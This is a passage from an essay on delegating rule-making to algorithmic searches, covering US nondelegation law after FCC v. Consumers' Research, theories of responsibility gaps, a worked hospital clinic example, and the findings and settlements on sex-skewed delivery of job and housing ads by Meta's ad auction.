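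Six of the nine justices rejected this argument. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in her opinion that a law letting the agency collect any amount up to 5 trillion dollars would include a numerical limit but wouldn't restrain the agency. The word "sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor. If you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and they order 500 pizzas, they haven't followed your instructions. The word restricts the FCC because the rest of the statute specifies who should benefit and requires the services to be essential, affordable and already in wide use.

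Suppose Congress told an agency to set taxes that maximise equality multiplied by productivity, and the agency used a search to find them. The formula probably counts as a general policy because it ranks every possible outcome, which a cap of 5 trillion dollars does not do. Being mathematical would not be enough by itself. But the formula contains no boundaries, because it would allow any tax on anyone that raised the score. Congress would have to add them as constraints, such as limits on who pays and how high rates may go.

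Checking compliance would be difficult. A court could ask for the score of the agency's taxes, but could not easily establish that no other taxes would score higher. The score also depends on a model of how people respond to taxes, which Congress would have to specify or leave to the agency. The U.S. Supreme Court gives content to vague phrases by reading them in the context of the whole statute, whereas a search uses only the formula and constraints. Still, given what has passed before, a formula with sensible constraints would very likely pass too.

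Critics would say this shows how weak the test is. The Cato Institute's *Supreme Court's Job after FCC v. Consumers' Research* objects that the test depends on two questions of degree that nobody can measure, and that federal courts applying it have done nothing to limit delegation for almost a century. Zaring (2026), in *Nondelegation in Winter (Again)*, is more sympathetic and reads the decision as a realistic acceptance that modern government needs broad delegations. The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, suggests that lower courts may develop the idea that greater power requires more guidance. If they do, a formula might give enough guidance for a narrow technical standard but not for a national income tax.

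The test allows the agency some policy judgment and isn't meant to settle every tradeoff. A legislature can therefore satisfy it completely without ever considering the rates at which the resulting rules trade one good for another.

### Approval by an agency

The same issue arises when an agency uses a search to choose its rules. Coglianese and Lehr imagine the federal workplace-safety agency building a simulation in which model employers respond to possible regulations, and a model of the agency picks the one that does best on an objective the real agency has set. They observe that such algorithms don't choose their own objectives, and expect this to be pivotal when courts assess the algorithms. Their summary for the Oxford Law Blogs (2017) adds that officials could justify a regulation on the ground that it optimises a well-constructed, policy-relevant objective, and could always disclose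 the objective's basic terms.

So the law might accept an official's approval of a rule because its score is high, even though such approval falls short of adoption. The argument is also weaker for systems that Coglianese and Lehr didn't have in mind in 2017. An agency that asks a language model for "fair and efficient" rules leaves the model to supply part of the objective, and the agency can't disclose that part because it never wrote it.

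The other half of the FCC case may come closest to a ruling on this. A private company forecasts the fund's expenses each quarter, and these forecasts largely determine what carriers pay. Consumers' Research complained that the FCC rubber-stamped them. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that it is enough if the company's figures can't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given." This is formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and on the Court's view the 81% would not be an objection.

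The opinion is right that frequent approval can have several explanations. The FCC may rarely change the forecasts because it isn't paying attention, because the company has already discussed them informally with officials, or because the task is so narrow that there is little to dispute. The same explanations could apply to a ministry that accepts every tax schedule its search returns. We would need to know what officials looked at, which we can't learn from the approval rate.

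FCC rules also handle gaps in a way that designers of rule searches could copy. If the rules are unclear or don't cover a situation, the company must ask the FCC rather than decide for itself. A search could likewise report ties and near-ties to officials, instead of silently returning one answer, so that they can actually use their right to fill gaps.

Courts disagree about whether the power to reverse a decision afterwards is enough. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes a split over a private body that enforces national horseracing rules on doping and safety. The Federal Trade Commission can overturn the body's penalties, but they take effect immediately unless someone grants a delay. One federal appeals court held that this "tail-end" review leaves the private body in charge of enforcement. Another upheld the arrangement, partly because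 the commission could make rules requiring the body to ask permission first. Requests for Supreme Court review of both decisions were pending in September 2026. An auction that goes live after an automatic check, and that engineers can withdraw later, is more like the horseracing arrangement than the one between the FCC and the company that advises it.

### Control without adoption

A principal may have every right to change a set of rules without ever having adopted their aims. For example, a company might own its auction model and data, set the weights, and be able to switch the auction off at any time, without noticing that the formula has begun to favour large advertisers over small ones. If residual control is enough to make an aim the company's own, favouring large advertisers is already one of its aims, but if the company must adopt the aim, it is not one yet.

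A principal can also adopt aims it can't change, as when a council votes for a school-matching scheme that national law would have imposed anyway.

Rights can also become hard to use. Diedrich (2026), in *Delegation Running Ratchet*, distinguishes what he calls the retrieval problem in American law from the question of whether a statute contains an intelligible principle. Simple majorities in Congress can pass a bill that gives the president a power, but if the president vetoes a bill to take it back, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses. A town can get into a similar position without any veto. After ten years with a learned school-matching scheme, the town still has the full right to replace it, but doing so is much harder because families have bought homes in reliance on the scheme and the staff who ran the old system have left.

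Adoption seems a better account than residual control of what makes an aim the principal's own. The company would have the same control rights if its formula favoured small advertisers, so those rights can't be what makes favouring large ones its aim. Residual control still matters because it lets the company change the formula. Once the company learns what the formula does and could easily change it, leaving it alone soon amounts to acceptance.

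One might object that this rewards ignorance, because a company that suspects its auction is squeezing small advertisers could refuse to investigate and say that it never adopted any such aim. That would be true, at least until the company had good reason to believe its suspicion. But it would have adopted a policy of not investigating, and whether it could escape blame that way is a separate question.

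## Who is responsible for what the rules do

"Responsible" can mean several things. For example, a company that chooses not to find out whether its auction is squeezing small advertisers may still deserve blame for the squeezing, and it may also owe the advertisers money.

Suppose a shop sign falls in a storm and breaks a cyclist's arm. The wind, the rusty bolts and the shopkeeper who hung the sign all helped cause the injury. The shopkeeper deserves blame only if they did something wrong, such as ignoring the rust. They owe the cyclist an explanation either way, because they can find out when someone last checked the bolts. They may also owe compensation even if they checked the bolts last week, since the law sometimes makes owners pay for damage regardless of fault.

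### The argument for a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible, and called this a responsibility gap. Roughly, the argument is:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour and change it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can't predict what it will learn, so they don't control what it does as a result.
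3. The machine isn't a moral agent, so it can't be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for what the machine does as a result of learning.

As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) puts the dilemma, society must then either ban the machine or accept the gap.

A party doesn't seem to need control over what caused a harm to owe compensation for it. An employer often has to pay when a delivery driver injures someone while working, although the employer doesn't control the driving. The employer chose to run deliveries, profits from them and can insure against accidents. These are also reasons to make a principal pay for the damage its rules cause, whether or not it could have predicted the rules.

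Blame more plausibly depends on control, but that control can come before the events that cause the harm. Someone who lights a bonfire in a dry field on a windy day can't steer the sparks, but they are to blame if the neighbour's barn burns down, since they could have left the fire unlit. A principal that can't predict which rules a search will select still controls whether to use the search. The principal is to blame only if delegating was unreasonable given what it knew. A ministry that tested its search carefully but got bad rules through bad luck is more like someone who lit a fire on a still, wet day and was caught out by a freak gust.

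The claim about prediction is also too strong. A casino can't predict where the ball will land, but it knows quite accurately what a roulette wheel will earn in a year. A principal is often in a better position than the casino, because it can test the rules before they apply to anyone, by running them on thousands of simulated participants and counting who gains and who loses. Matthias's point applies better to rules that keep changing in use, such as those of the Meituan auction network, which retrains every day, and to participants unlike any in the tests.

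Some people question whether the AI system has to be excluded from responsibility. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold an AI system or an associated entity, such as its owner, accountable when the system could do significant harm. It considers cases where nobody can identify an owner the hardest. Such cases should be rare among mechanisms, because somebody has to collect the payments and enforce the allocation.

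In his conclusion, Matthias also treats responsibility as a single thing. In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four gaps, which *AUDITA* (2026) lists as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame. There is a gap in moral accountability if the people involved can't explain a decision to others, and in public accountability if officials can't explain it to citizens. There is a gap in active responsibility, which concerns future harm, if the people who build and run a system don't see preventing that harm as their job.

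A ministry could have one of these gaps without the others. If it tested a tax schedule carefully before adopting it, perhaps nobody deserves blame for a harm the tests missed, but officials can still publish the formula and explain why the schedule scored well. None of the gaps concerns compensation, which the ministry could pay from a fund even if it had all four.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think nobody can close the gap, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope. It also mentions Goetze's proposal that people can bear vicarious responsibility for a machine through moral entanglement with it. A parent who apologises for a window their child broke does something similar. For rules that a search selects, the deflationists seem mostly right about explanation and compensation but less clearly right about blame, because a person who did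 nothing wrong doesn't admit guilt by apologising.

John Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, moral reasons conflict and no option satisfies them all. A doctor with one donor kidney and two patients who need it may think about the decision for years. People can respond to such a choice by telling themselves that nothing was lost, by making it and bearing the consequences, or by passing it to someone else, who then has the burden. Danaher thinks that passing it to a machine burdens people less, provided that we accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

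This argument has some force for tied kidney-exchange plans, although a lottery would spare the doctor just as well and its odds are easier to explain. It has less force when the choice only looks tragic, since a search can return a painful tradeoff that a different decision earlier in the delegation chain would have removed.

### Five people and a clinic

Suppose a hospital has 100 clinic appointments a week, and 60 townspeople and 60 villagers ask for one. The hospital sends the other 20 people to a hospital two hours away. Townspeople keep 90% of their appointments, but villagers keep only 80% because some appointments start before the first bus arrives.

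The hospital's board asks for fewer wasted appointments. An economist turns this into an objective, the number of appointments that patients keep. An engineer builds a model that uses patients' records and addresses to predict how likely they are to turn up. A developer supplies the search software, which the engineer allows to set who gets an appointment but not at what time. The booking manager puts the resulting rule into use.

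The best rule gives appointments to all 60 townspeople and to 40 villagers, who keep 54 + 32 = 86 of them. If the hospital drew lots, about 50 people from each group would get appointments and keep 45 + 40 = 85. The rule therefore saves one appointment a week, and the hospital sends away 20 villagers instead of about 10.

| Who | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
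| Board | The goal says nothing about who the hospital sends away | Ask for that figure before approving the rule, and set a limit |
| Economist | The formula gives a kept appointment the same value whoever keeps it | Add a penalty for sending away more of one group |
| Engineer | Villagers miss early appointments because of the bus | Let the search choose times as well as patients |
| Developer | Very different rules often have nearly the same score | Make the software list the close alternatives |
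| Booking manager | Everyone the hospital sends away lives in a village | Suspend the rule and report the problem |

The economist could have evened out the two groups' refusals with a very small penalty, just over 0.05 kept appointments per person of difference between them. Giving one villager's place to a townsperson adds 0.1 kept appointments but widens the difference by two people, so the penalty would outweigh the gain.

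The engineer could have provided the best remedy by having villagers' appointments scheduled after the bus arrived. If villagers then kept 90% of them, patients would keep 90 appointments out of 100 whoever got them, so favouring the town would not raise attendance. The hospital would also waste fewer appointments than under the selected rule. But an engineer working from attendance records might never hear about the bus.

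The booking manager had the clearest evidence, because the first ten people the hospital sent away were all villagers. If the hospital had been drawing lots, the chance of that would have been less than one in a thousand. The manager is also the person angry patients will meet. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who takes the blame for a failure that a wider arrangement produced. It would be unfair to blame the manager for the formula, but reasonable to ask why the rule was still running after a month.

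### Whether the shares add up

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to find anyone responsible for it. At the clinic, nobody set out to send villagers away, and each decision might have looked reasonable to the person who made it.

The five parties can each deserve only a little blame for a large harm, even though each had some control. Five people who were each slightly careless may each deserve slight blame, and together they needn't deserve as much as one person who arranged the same result on purpose. Compensation, however, has to add up to the full loss. If the ten extra villagers each spend 50 dollars a week on travel, the loss is 500 dollars a week, and the villagers bear whatever the five parties don't pay.

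*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a counterfactual notion of responsibility, in which, roughly, someone is responsible for an outcome if they could have prevented it. A decision procedure has a gap when no participant is responsible in this sense. Suppose three board members all vote for a harmful rule that needs only two votes. No member could have stopped it alone, so by this test nobody is responsible. The test seems too lenient, since all three voted for the rule.

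The clinic case also passes this test easily. The board, the economist and the engineer could each have prevented the harm alone, and the manager could have ended it. Only the developer would have needed help, because someone at the hospital would have had to read the list of alternatives and act on it. There is no responsibility gap, but responsibility is spread over several people, each of whom can blame the others.

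It may be impossible to avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility without concentrating power. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Braham and van Hees about a kind of group decision procedure in which members judge options by several criteria. Such a procedure can avoid both problems only if one person dictates the result. Without going that far, the hospital could leave the five decisions where they are, require one named person to check who would lose out before a rule takes effect, and give that person the power to stop it.

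A named reviewer would also make the harm less likely. Suppose each of the five, working carefully, would miss the problem half the time, and their mistakes are independent. All five would then miss it about 3% of the time. But if each relies on the others and so misses it 90% of the time, all five would miss it 59% of the time, which is worse than the 50% for one careful person.

*AUDITA* proposes keeping records that would let an auditor work out what caused a bad outcome in a system of AI agents. The hospital could also repeat its rule search, changing one decision at a time. It would find that the bus problem disappears when the search can choose appointment times. That would establish a cause, but not whether the engineer should have known about the bus, which depends on what people in that job normally ask.

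### Job advertisements on Facebook

Online advertising provides a real case in which a harmful pattern emerged although no advertiser had asked for it. When an employer places a job ad on Facebook, it chooses who is eligible to see the ad. Facebook's owner, Meta, then decides which of those people actually see it, by running an auction among ads each time there is a space to fill. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the ads:

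$$\text{total value}=\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer bids 10 dollars a click for an ad for a lumber job, and Meta predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women would click on it. Leaving the quality score aside, the ad is worth 20 cents when the user is a man and 10 cents when the user is a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 15 cents in both cases, the auction shows the lumber ad to every man and no women, even though men are only twice as likely to click on it by Meta's prediction.

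Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran tests on the real platform. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, and the ads they compared had the same eligible audience. In the most extreme results, the ads reached an audience that was 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs with taxi companies.

Ali and colleagues found more than one cause. The audience for identical ads was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one, apparently because other advertisers bid more for women's attention. The picture in an ad also mattered. When the researchers made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that they looked like blank white squares, Facebook still delivered them differently. This suggests that software was classifying the images and predicting who would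 be interested before users had reacted to them.

Differences in qualifications don't explain the skew. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) compared ads for delivery drivers at Domino's and Instacart, whose drivers need similar qualifications but differ in the proportion of women. Facebook's delivery of the ads showed a statistically significant skew by sex, while LinkedIn's delivery of the same ads showed none.

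Later tests in Europe found similar patterns. The campaign group Global Witness ran real job ads in several countries in 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher. Meta has responded to such findings by saying that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender. This answers complaints about advertisers, but the tests examined what Meta does after advertisers have made their choices.

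### The American settlement and its side effects

The United States sued Meta in June 2022 over housing ads. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes the government's objections to the targeting options Meta gave advertisers, a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and the delivery system. Meta agreed to stop using the tool for housing ads, change its delivery system and pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denies any liability or wrongdoing.

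The new delivery system compares an ad's actual audience with its eligible one. For each sex, it takes the share of views that users of that sex would be expected to receive, based on all the ads they have recently seen, and the share they did receive. It adds up the differences, ignoring their signs, and halves the total. If men and women should each receive half the views and an ad goes 90% to men, the figure is

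$$\tfrac12\left(|0.5-0.9|+|0.5-0.1|\right)=0.4$$

When the figure is too high, a machine-learning module raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gives the target for sex as 0.1 or less in 91.7% of the housing ads covered by the agreement, which put Meta under court oversight until June 27, 2026. Meta has also voluntarily applied the system to job and credit ads.

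The settlement replaced the old objective with a new one, and Imana and colleagues found that the new one also permits tradeoffs that the people who wrote it probably didn't want. Suppose an ad reaches 900 men and 100 women. Meta could reduce the measured gap to zero by showing the ad to only 100 men, which wouldn't help any women. It could also close the gap by showing the ad to the same 100 women nine times each, because the measure counts views rather than people.

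Imana and colleagues then ran pairs of identical ads with and without the new system. The system reduced the skew, but each ad reached fewer people, and reaching each person cost advertisers more. An alternative that split the ad's budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the tradeoff was unnecessary. Under Meta's version, employers and landlords who had never asked for a skewed audience paid part of the cost of correcting it.

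### The Dutch and French findings

On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex when showing job ads in the Netherlands. MediaLaws reports that Meta failed to rebut the presumption of discrimination raised by tests and acknowledged that its algorithm could use gender data. The Institute, whose opinions aren't binding, concluded that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

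Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* treats the finding as still standing. It is an October 2026 interview with Berty Bannor, a lawyer for one of the groups that brought the case. The groups also complained of age discrimination, but the Institute found none. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. Its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) describes tests in which women made up 94% of the audience for a childcare job ad and men 85% of the audience for a pilot job ad. The report doesn't name the platform, but Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) identifies it as Meta's. The watchdog gave the platform three months to make its job ads non-discriminatory. The watchdog's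 decisions aren't binding either, but if a company ignores a recommendation, the watchdog can order it to act by a deadline and, if that fails, publish a report naming the company.

### Who answers for the skew

Many people helped cause the skew. Users clicked on some ads more than others, rival advertisers bid up the price of women's attention, and employers chose the pictures for their ads. Meta wrote the objective and ran the auction. Most of the other contributors deserve little or no blame. An employer who chose a neutral audience couldn't see the bids Meta made on its behalf, and a woman who didn't click on an ad for a lumber job did nothing wrong.

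Before 2019 researchers had suggested that ad delivery might skew audiences, but nobody outside Meta had demonstrated it. When the US housing department sued that year, Meta replied that there was no evidence that its delivery system played a role. Yet outsiders found such evidence for less than $10,000. Meta had far better data and could easily have found out, so it can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know. Continuing without a repair after the 2019 results was even harder to excuse.

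Meta would have earned at least as much if women had clicked on the lumber job ads as often as men, so the skew against women was at most a side effect that Meta foresaw rather than a goal.

### When the law asks about intent

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which requires intent, from disparate impact, which doesn't. The 2022 complaint accused Meta of both. For disparate treatment, it alleged that Meta intentionally classified users by characteristics such as sex and race, and designed algorithms that relied on them. So even this claim alleged an intent to use the characteristics, not a wish to exclude anyone. The disparate impact claim rested on the algorithms' effects on different groups.

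European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. *Recruiter of computer?*, a guide for employers from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), gives the example of software that rejects applicants with a gap in their CV. The criterion looks harmless, but more women than men may have such a gap. French law defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that is liable to put some people at a particular disadvantage. Neither test depends on what the employer or platform was trying to achieve.

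Defendants can usually still justify a practice, for instance by showing that it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, but the burden is on them once the figures raise a presumption of discrimination. The Dutch finding therefore connects two kinds of responsibility, since Meta owed an explanation and lost because the one it gave wasn't good enough.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, worry that no one may be liable. Developers may lack the mental state the law requires, users may be too far from the decision, and the system can't bear legal duties. They propose scoring each system from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, volition, persistence and coherence, and supervising those with a higher average more closely. Their worry is reasonable for crimes and other wrongs that require a guilty mind, but it applies much less to the Facebook case, where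 two equality bodies found against Meta without identifying anyone who wanted the skew. An ad auction might also get a low score on their scale, because it predicts clicks and ranks ads without making long-term plans, so supervision based on the score could overlook it.

Suppliers can be liable as well as principals. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant is suing Workday, saying that employers using its screening software rejected him for more than 100 positions. Mondaq's *AI On The Layoff List*, a legal summary from July 2026, reports that the court allowed the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent to proceed, because the employers had plausibly delegated rejecting candidates to its software. The court hasn't found Workday liable. If it does, the employers could still be liable too, since the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law has long held employers responsible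 for what a supplier's tools do.

The same summary describes two developments that weaken these tests in practice. The US government has told its agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority, although private plaintiffs can still bring them. And in May 2026 the court in the Workday case let the company withhold the results of its bias testing because its lawyers had directed the testing to give legal advice. A company can therefore learn what its own rules do and avoid explaining it to the people affected.

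When liability doesn't require intent, a principal may have to pay for a tradeoff it never wanted or even noticed. Being liable doesn't show that the principal aimed for the tradeoff, any more than it shows that the shopkeeper aimed to injure the cyclist. A principal can also knowingly adopt a harsh tradeoff and owe nothing. In most markets, for example, a seller can legally take the buyer's whole gain for an extra 0.02 in revenue.
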